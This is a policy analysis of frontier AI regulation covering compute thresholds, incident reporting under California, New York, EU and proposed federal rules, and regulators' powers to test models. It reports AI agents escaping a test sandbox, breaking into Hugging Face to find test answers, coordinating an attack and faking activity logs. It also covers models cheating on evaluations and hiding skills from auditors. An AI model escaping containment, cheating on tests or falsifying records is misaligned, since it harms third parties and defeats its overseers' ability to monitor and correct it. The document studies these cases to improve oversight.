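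Distillation is one way to do this. A developer has a large "teacher" model write text and trains a smaller "student" model on it. Suppose the student has 30 billion weights and learns from 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which were written by a teacher with 400 billion weights. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so generating the teacher's text takes another 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12), or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which also counts under Recital 111 of the AI Act. The total is still only 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold, because it excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

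In California, a student model is probably exempt even if a large developer built it, because the developer's published framework has to cover only its frontier models. The state counts modifications to an earlier model toward the frontier threshold, but a student normally starts as a separate model.

The laws differ in how they can be updated. The Commission can amend the EU's thresholds without passing a new act, and it can designate individual models in the meantime. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Under the Act's criteria, the Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower the threshold. The restriction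 would protect small companies from gradually stricter rules, but only Congress could extend the law to a new generation of models that need less compute.

Compute is still the best first filter for deciding who must declare, because a developer knows it before training and outsiders can check the declared figure against chips and electricity use, much as nuclear inspectors check a plant's books against its material. No benchmark has both advantages. Using compute alone is a weakness, however, and the EU's rules are better designed because they combine a compute threshold with a power to designate models.

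### Who checks a declaration

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape SB 53, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Under this approach, the state lets developers design their own safety practices, because they know most about their models, and then checks what they report. SB 53 does let developers design their own practices, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

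California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send, but it does not expressly require anyone to review their quarterly summaries of internal risk. New York's law has the same gap. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review both.

Whistleblowers are a check on developers, and California's SB 53 protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the most serious risks. New York's law lacks such protections, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington research centre. CSIS also notes that both states place duties only on developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, also covered companies that supply computing power. If suppliers also had to declare training runs, officials could notice one that a developer had left out. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a similar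 check when two countries declare the same shipment of a chemical.

The best evidence on unchecked declarations comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It reviewed part of one of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes on its own models, and had access to some non-public evidence. The review was not part of any state's procedure, but the report contains the same kind of self-assessment that developers summarise for California.

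In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on AI taking over AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Anthropic had drawn on a survey of how its staff used its models, but METR thought this provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way the survey framed its questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. According to METR, the report also relied substantially on evidence that outsiders could not see.

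METR also thought that Anthropic's overall argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. An official who had only the company's summary could easily overlook such a gap. METR later examined the acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

A ban on false statements is a weak remedy for faults like these, because a report can have them without being dishonest. Both states exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company can sincerely misjudge how fast its own research is moving, and no official would know, because the summary on file would be the company's own.

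METR's review covered one company, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of other developers' reports. Companies that refuse reviewers such access may well report less carefully. Anthropic had shared some of its non-public evidence with METR as part of other collaborations. A regulator with a right to the data would not have to rely on a developer's goodwill.

Others accept the existing laws as a starting point. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right way to begin with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and says California will need stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. These are reasonable arguments for starting with declarations, but they also make accuracy more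 important, since later laws will rest on what developers report.

New York may be the first to act, with a proposed second version of the RAISE Act that would require audits by state-licensed firms, give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development and possibly limit companies' computing resources (Fox-Sowell, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). The state has also set up a research centre to examine whether AI systems are safe and secure (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). Its researchers could help officials understand the summaries they receive.

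### Free speech and trade secrets

American developers can object that the First Amendment limits what a government may force a company to say. Courts generally accept duties to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer* (1985). They are much more suspicious of laws that make a company give an opinion.

In the United States, companies can challenge a duty to report to the government as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a California duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content. It treated that duty as compelled speech even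 though the assessments were for the government rather than the public. Keeping California's quarterly summaries confidential would therefore not fully protect the requirement from a similar challenge.

Defenders of the AI laws have a good reply, because the court in *NetChoice* objected to the subject of the assessments and left room for laws that require companies to measure and report other kinds of risk from their services. SB 53 is about deaths, weapons and cyberattacks, and developers set their own thresholds for them. A challenger could answer that a model's text is speech, and that judging whether it gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon means judging content. A court could accept that argument against the risk summaries, but it would be much harder to make against a registry of names and addresses, or a duty to report how much compute a training run used. A legislature that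 fears a lawsuit should put the duties to report plain facts in a separate provision, so that they remain in force if a court strikes down the rest.

The trade-secret objection has more practical force, because a detailed account of how a developer trained its model could be worth a great deal to a competitor. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret. Both states also exempt the internal-risk summaries from public-records requests.

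These protections answer most of the objection to publication, and that objection does not justify withholding the same facts from the authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a company could not claim compensation for the disclosure of trade secrets it gave a regulator knowing that the law allowed disclosure, but might have a claim if the law had promised confidentiality. The government can therefore demand trade secrets even when it might have to pay for publishing them.

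The risk of leaks grows with the number of offices that hold the reports. New York's office may pass summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel between states. That would be safer than separate arrangements in every state, although a single breach could then expose many developers.

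## Reporting serious incidents

A quarterly risk summary may reach officials three months after something has gone wrong. Incident reports have a fixed deadline and should arrive much sooner. A duty to send them can still fail if the definition of an incident leaves out the event, the developer does not know enough for the reporting period to begin, or the office that receives the report has no duty to act on it.

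### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as either an event that caused harm or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. It notes that experts had not agreed on a definition by July 2025. Lawmakers still differ, mostly over near misses.

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site:

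- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk, as the state defines it, comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

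Deception is the only one of these incidents that a developer must report before anyone has been harmed. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless it led to death or injury, and by then it would probably be too late to recover every copy.

New York's final law largely follows California's definition. An earlier text of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, was broader. It included a frontier model acting autonomously in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

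The proposed FRONTIER Act leaves out the injury conditions in California's law. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have to report any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent it was able to switch off. The November revisions add near misses and incidents that a developer should have known about. They also add deception of the developer, which the July text covered only with the same condition about catastrophic risk as California's law.

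A separate federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is broader still. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). It covers attempts by a model to evade oversight, credible attempts to steal model weights, and some dangerous capabilities even if no one has used them. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. A finding like that would be reportable under the bill.

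The bill also has a near-miss clause, which covers serious harm that was reasonably likely and that only luck or a third party prevented. The clause does not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the harm. This limit is sensible because it directs officials to cases where the safeguards failed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act's definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting these incidents and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list.

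### The clock, the report and the recipient

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Is harm necessary? | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, except for deception | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
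| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force until 1 January 2027 | As in California | Reasonable belief that an incident has happened | 72 hours | State office within the financial regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty in the AI Act | Usually; a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
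| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | No | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | No, except for catastrophic harm | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; the police for the 24-hour notice |

California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a slow investigation can postpone the deadline. A "reasonable belief" test is better because a company with strong evidence has to report before it is certain. But a company that barely monitors its agents may never form that belief. The "should have known" language in the FRONTIER Act would in practice make poor monitoring punishable after the fact, since a company cannot file a timely report about an incident it has not noticed.

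The European reporting deadlines are shortest for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, where other operators may need a warning. The deadline for reporting a death is longer, presumably because it can take more time to establish whether the model contributed.

A report written within two or three days will have gaps. The European code therefore calls for updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. Moran's bill also requires supplements, whereas California only allows the developer to amend its report.

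According to Counsel Stack, a report in California need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The European code also asks for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including which safeguards failed. Officials need that information to work out whether other developers have the same weakness.

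The California office accepts reports from developers and the public through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. It must review developers' reports but not the public's. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and from 2027 it must produce an annual summary without names. The reporting section does not require it to investigate incidents or warn other developers. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot get the reports through records requests and that legislators may receive redacted copies.

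Moran's bill would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report of imminent or ongoing serious risk, and within 30 days of other reports. Neither this bill nor California's law requires a developer to tell the victim of an attack that its model was responsible.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents ran in an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously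 unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and entered Hugging Face's systems, partly with stolen credentials, to look for the answers to the test.

About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Drawing on METR's findings, Mission Local reported that they also faked parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that the company tried to trace the attack with American models, but their safeguards hindered this, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead.

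Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to CFO Dive, and said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI therefore knew by 21 July at the latest that its agents were responsible. If every rule had been in force, the deadlines counted from that day would have been as follows.

| Rule | Was a report due? | Latest date | Recipient |
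|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state says no, but the deception test leaves room for doubt | 5 August | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act (not yet in force) | Same doubt as in California | 24 July | State office within the financial regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 26 July | AI Office |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes, if the Commerce Department had designated the models | 28 July | Secretary of Commerce |
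| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Probably, as a loss of control | 24 July | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". This is right for the parts of the definition that depend on harm, since there is no sign that anyone was injured or that the damage came near $1 billion, the law's minimum for a catastrophe. It is harder to say whether the hack met the part on deception. The statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Faking logs was not part of the task. KQED, however, wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

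A report was then due only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on another company and falsified some of the records their developer might use to reconstruct the attack. That seems like fairly good evidence of increased risk, although the statute does not specify how large the increase must be.

Moran's bill also has a narrow exception for evaluations. It applies only if the test is the sole cause of the behaviour, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI's test called for hacking inside a closed environment, so it was not the sole cause of an attack on a real company. The near-miss clause could apply as well, because Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

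Whether the breach had to be reported under European rules depends partly on whether the AI Act covers internal testing. Coverage is less doubtful for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which OpenAI distinguished from a more capable "pre-release" model. One could also argue that the breach caused none of the harms in the act's definition of a serious incident, even though it fits the code's category.

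According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, before any date in the table. The outside review of the incident did not examine what the company knew and when. If the signs in May were enough for a reasonable belief, a 72-hour reporting duty could have alerted officials weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The company has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state is now suing OpenAI over the attack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)).

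### Event reports from nuclear plants

Operators of American nuclear plants report events that are far less dramatic. They must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and usually send a written report within 60 days. They have to report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the plant never needed the system. The written report covers the cause, the safety consequences, the corrective action and any similar events at the plant, and the NRC publishes it. Operators of some 90 reactors now file a few hundred of these reports a year, compared with thousands a year in the mid-1980s.

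The NRC's analysts use the reports to estimate how close a plant came to damaging its reactor core. Suppose a plant discovers that one of its two emergency pumps has been broken for a month. If the chance of needing a pump in that month was 1 in 100, and the chance that the other pump would also have failed was 1 in 1,000, the estimated probability of core damage is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

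The NRC calls an event a precursor if this figure is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Analysts can then compare events at different plants and follow the trend, even though none of the events has hurt anyone.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed the danger of failing to share such information. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not learn what had gone wrong. When a similar valve stuck open at their plant, they made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

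AI regulators cannot yet copy the NRC's calculation, because no one has reliable figures for how often each safeguard fails. They could start collecting those figures by having developers report how many times agents got past an isolated environment, whether monitoring detected it, and what stopped them. After enough reports, officials would at least know which safeguards tend to fail together.

### Near misses in aviation

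In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and has received roughly two million so far. NASA's analysts read them, remove identifying details, send alerts about urgent hazards and put many of the reports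 in a public database. The reports help analysts discover hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are, since no one knows how many incidents go unreported.

A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it another way. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot who has broken the rules within the previous five years cannot use it. The FAA gives up some penalties because often only the crew knows what happened. Punishing an honest mistake would do little to prevent the next one, while a report might reveal a confusing chart that has misled dozens of other pilots.

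After one of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, Anthropic said that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented it, CFO Dive reported. Other developers could easily apply that lesson. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already signed a private agreement to share some of this information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but it is unclear how it is used, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

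Aviation's practice of giving reporters anonymity and immunity works much less well for AI companies themselves. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so almost any useful description of an incident will identify the company. A developer also decides how much to spend on monitoring and when to release a model, and it profits from those decisions. If reporting gave it immunity, it could take a known risk, report the result and avoid a penalty.

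Individual engineers, like pilots, may be the only people who know that someone skipped a check or dismissed an alert, and they may have made the mistake themselves. A confidential reporting programme could protect them from punishment while leaving the company liable. An office that does not regulate developers would be the natural choice to run it. Companies would still have to report serious incidents, as airlines do, whether or not an engineer had come forward.

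### Too many reports and too few

A broad definition could produce more reports than officials can read. METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as the Institute for Law & AI noted in a commentary on the Hugging Face breach. Moran's bill covers attempts to get round safeguards as well as successes. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 involves such an attempt, it would have 100 reportable events a day, or 36,500 a year. Three such developers would produce more reports a year than the American aviation system sends to NASA.

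Officials could ask for monthly totals of these attempts, and for individual reports only when an agent reached an outside system, disabled monitoring or obtained weights. The bill allows the Commerce Department to do something like this, since the department's regulations must minimise undue burden and duplication.

Duplicate reporting is likely because one incident could require separate reports to California, New York and the EU. California's emergency office can designate a federal rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow that rule instead. The FRONTIER Act would go further by barring new state obligations.

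The more immediate problem is too few reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If California's office receives no reports, it cannot easily tell whether nothing has happened, the definition of an incident is too narrow, or companies are not reporting incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI doing so. They may have looked harder after reading the news, or they may have known for some time, but in either case the law had not brought these incidents to light.

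A narrow definition also makes under-reporting harder to prove. A company that decides an incident is not reportable need not tell anyone about the decision. Regulators could require developers to log the incidents they decided not to report, with reasons, so that officials could check these decisions later. This would place little burden on developers and would be more useful than another deadline.

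### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal incidents that a developer has missed or hidden. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief directors every quarter. The bill also exempts these employees' reports from public-records requests.

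The protection depends on an employee's job, so it may not cover a contractor or an engineer who trains models and happens to find falsified logs. General whistleblowing laws may help them, but people should not have to guess which law applies before they risk their careers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because the July text lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. But the bill lacks protection against retaliation, which the June discussion draft included, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Confidentiality gives little protection when only a few people at a company knew about the incident,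 because the company can guess who reported it.

The EU's AI Office opened a secure, anonymous channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's general law against retaliation has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

### Reports as evidence in court

Lawyers may advise a developer to write as little as possible in an incident report if a prosecutor or a victim can use it in court. Moran's bill would therefore bar anyone from using a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence in a case against the developer that submitted it. The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

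Officials could still use a report to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, and anyone could sue using facts they obtained independently. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a state could build its case on the victim's records and the developer's public statements. But if only the developer knew about an incident, a victim might never find the evidence.

The restriction on using incident reports in regulation goes too far. If reports showed that one developer's agents kept escaping through the same weakness, officials could act against an immediate danger, but the developer could challenge a lasting requirement that relied on those reports. Aviation law has a better rule for lawsuits. Courts cannot admit National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in a damages suit, but lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for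 AI would keep a developer's early account and tentative explanation out of a damages suit, but would let the court use the logs and the regulator use the whole report.

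## Demanding documents and testing the model

An incident report covers only what a developer has noticed. To learn what a model could do before anything goes wrong, officials need the developer's records and a way to test the model themselves. The EU's AI Office has been able to demand both since August 2026. By early December, it had publicly used only its power to demand information.

### What evaluators learn at each level of access

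Suppose evaluators want to know whether the example model with 400 billion weights could help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

Evaluators with the most limited access send queries through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses, and read the answers. If the model writes working attack code, they have proof that it can. A refusal is much less informative, because the model may lack the skill, it may have the skill but decline to use it, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer.

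Testing a version without safeguards mostly rules out the last two explanations. If a model that never refuses still fails at the attacks, it probably can't do them, at least with the tools and prompts the evaluators tried. Evaluators also need the normal version to see how much difference the safeguards make.

A model can also fail at a task because its training has hidden a skill without removing it. Evaluators with fine-tuning access can check for this by training the model a little further, perhaps on a few hundred examples of successful attacks, and testing it again. A large improvement after so little training suggests that most of the ability was already there. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) reports that leading methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge could be undone within 16 steps of fine-tuning. An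 evaluator who could only query the model might have reported that the knowledge was gone.

Developers can offer fine-tuning on their own servers without handing over the weights. Evaluators with direct access to the weights can also study the model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. They can look for patterns that accompany deception, then suppress a pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. These methods are still imperfect, so finding nothing suspicious inside a model is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

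Training records help evaluators interpret test results. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score means little. If the developer rewarded the model whenever a monitor approved of its reasoning, the model may have learned to produce reasoning that the monitor approves. Evaluators can't reliably determine either fact from the weights, so they need the training records even when they have full access to the model.

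*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an experiment that compared auditors with different access. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. This is good evidence that access matters, but it comes from four teams and one deliberately altered model. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped more, since the successful teams had both.

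### The EU procedure

The AI Office usually begins with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's first tool of choice. The Office can use its formal powers when these talks are not enough.

The Commission's first formal power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can ask for the technical documentation that the AI Act already requires, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, list the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel, a group of independent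 experts who advise the Office, can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

Before requesting information or access to a model, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the Office is considering a request for access, they discuss the developer's internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The developer might produce results that make a government test unnecessary, or explain which settings bring out the model's full ability. The dialogue also gives advance notice to a developer with something to hide, which may be why the Office is not required to hold one.

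The next power is to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds, and the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states:

- The Office wants to check whether the developer is complying with the act, and the information it has requested is insufficient.
- The Office wants to investigate EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

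Only the first ground requires the Office to request documents before testing a model. Neither ground provides for routine testing of every new model, and a developer may release a model during an evaluation unless the Commission orders it not to. A developer that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as for other breaches, which is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* page has the full list of breaches.

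The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires any Commission decision demanding access to a model to specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The decision can also set minimum speeds and volumes. Without these minimums, a developer could grant access but allow very few queries, such as ten an hour.

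Access can include:

- APIs and internal access
- source code
- weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees

The list does not mention fine-tuning, versions without safeguards, or training records. Employee-level access should normally cover the first two, and the developer must also remove any constraint that would "materially impede" a proper evaluation. The Office can request the records under Article 91. It should still name all three in its decisions, because a company could otherwise argue about them until the deadline passes.

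Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Office could easily defend a demand for weights if it suspected a hidden ability, but would find it much harder if it were checking a copyright policy. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, through procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, but none of these links automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban might leave the Office with hardly anyone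 to appoint. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The regulation sets no standard deadline for access and no minimum or maximum length for an evaluation. The Commission sets both for each case. It can extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons before the deadline expires.

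*Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives developers until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations for general-purpose models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. This extension covers OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, but not GPT-5, which came out a few days after the cut-off. Hardly any model near today's frontier is old enough to benefit. It is less clear whether a developer could refuse an evaluation of an older model until 2027, because the article delays developers' obligations but does not mention the Office's power to investigate systemic risks.

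### How the Office has used these powers

The Office sent its first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, it also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the Commission's questions to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It did not send these questions to some leading developers because it had already been in close contact with them. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

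Euractiv reported that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company for failing to answer that. This is gentler than the act appears to require, since Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request and does not mention a second one. Giving a warning first matters little when the Office is asking about a written policy, but it would matter more if the Office needed the logs of an agent that was still running.

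In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had attacked outside organisations, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

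Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. No evaluation under Article 92 was public by then.

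The AI Act exempts research, so it may not cover internal testing, a doubt that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised. This doubt is also an obstacle to demanding access to models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts reject that argument, the Office may have to wait until a model is on the market before it can demand access. In that case, it could not have demanded access to the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

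In November several civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to have the Commission follow up its requests with evaluations, and to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. They are right that a questionnaire about security mainly produces the company's own description of its security. The powers were only four months old, though, and when the Office is checking compliance it has to try to get the information from documents before it evaluates a model. The summer's attacks would be a reasonable basis for the second kind of evaluation, which doesn't require the Office to try documents first.

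### Senator Warner's bill

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner proposed, would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. Officials would not have to request access or give a reason. The access would include the weights, configuration files and software needed to run the model.

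The bill defines a frontier model by ability instead of compute. The definition covers a model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or that someone could modify to perform that well. A new board within NIST would develop tests for deciding which abilities qualify. The definition could cover a small, efficient model that the compute thresholds miss. But a developer would have to know three weeks before release whether its model qualifies, and finding out what a modified version could do requires fine-tuning the model, which takes time.

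The NSA would run a secure test-bed where hospitals, power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could see how a new model affects their systems before the public gets it. Their software suppliers could take part too. Outside researchers would also have access, with limits on what they publish to protect classified or proprietary information.

After testing, the NSA would share "voluntary security guidance" to help developers protect their models and prevent foreign actors from using them for hacking, weapons or surveillance. It could not order a developer to follow the guidance or to hold back the release. The guidance provision doesn't mention domestic criminals or models that escape control, although the NSA might notice both dangers during its tests. The bill's testing section also doesn't limit how the NSA may use its findings in its own intelligence work. Because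 the NSA breaks into foreign computers, it has an obvious interest in models that are good at hacking, and foreign governments will probably notice that.

The penalty clause is strange. A developer breaks the law by failing to give the NSA access on time. The fine, however, is at least $100,000 for each day the model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". Suppose a developer provides access only ten days before release and the NSA sends its guidance 40 days after release. The minimum fine is

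40 × $100,000 = $4 million.

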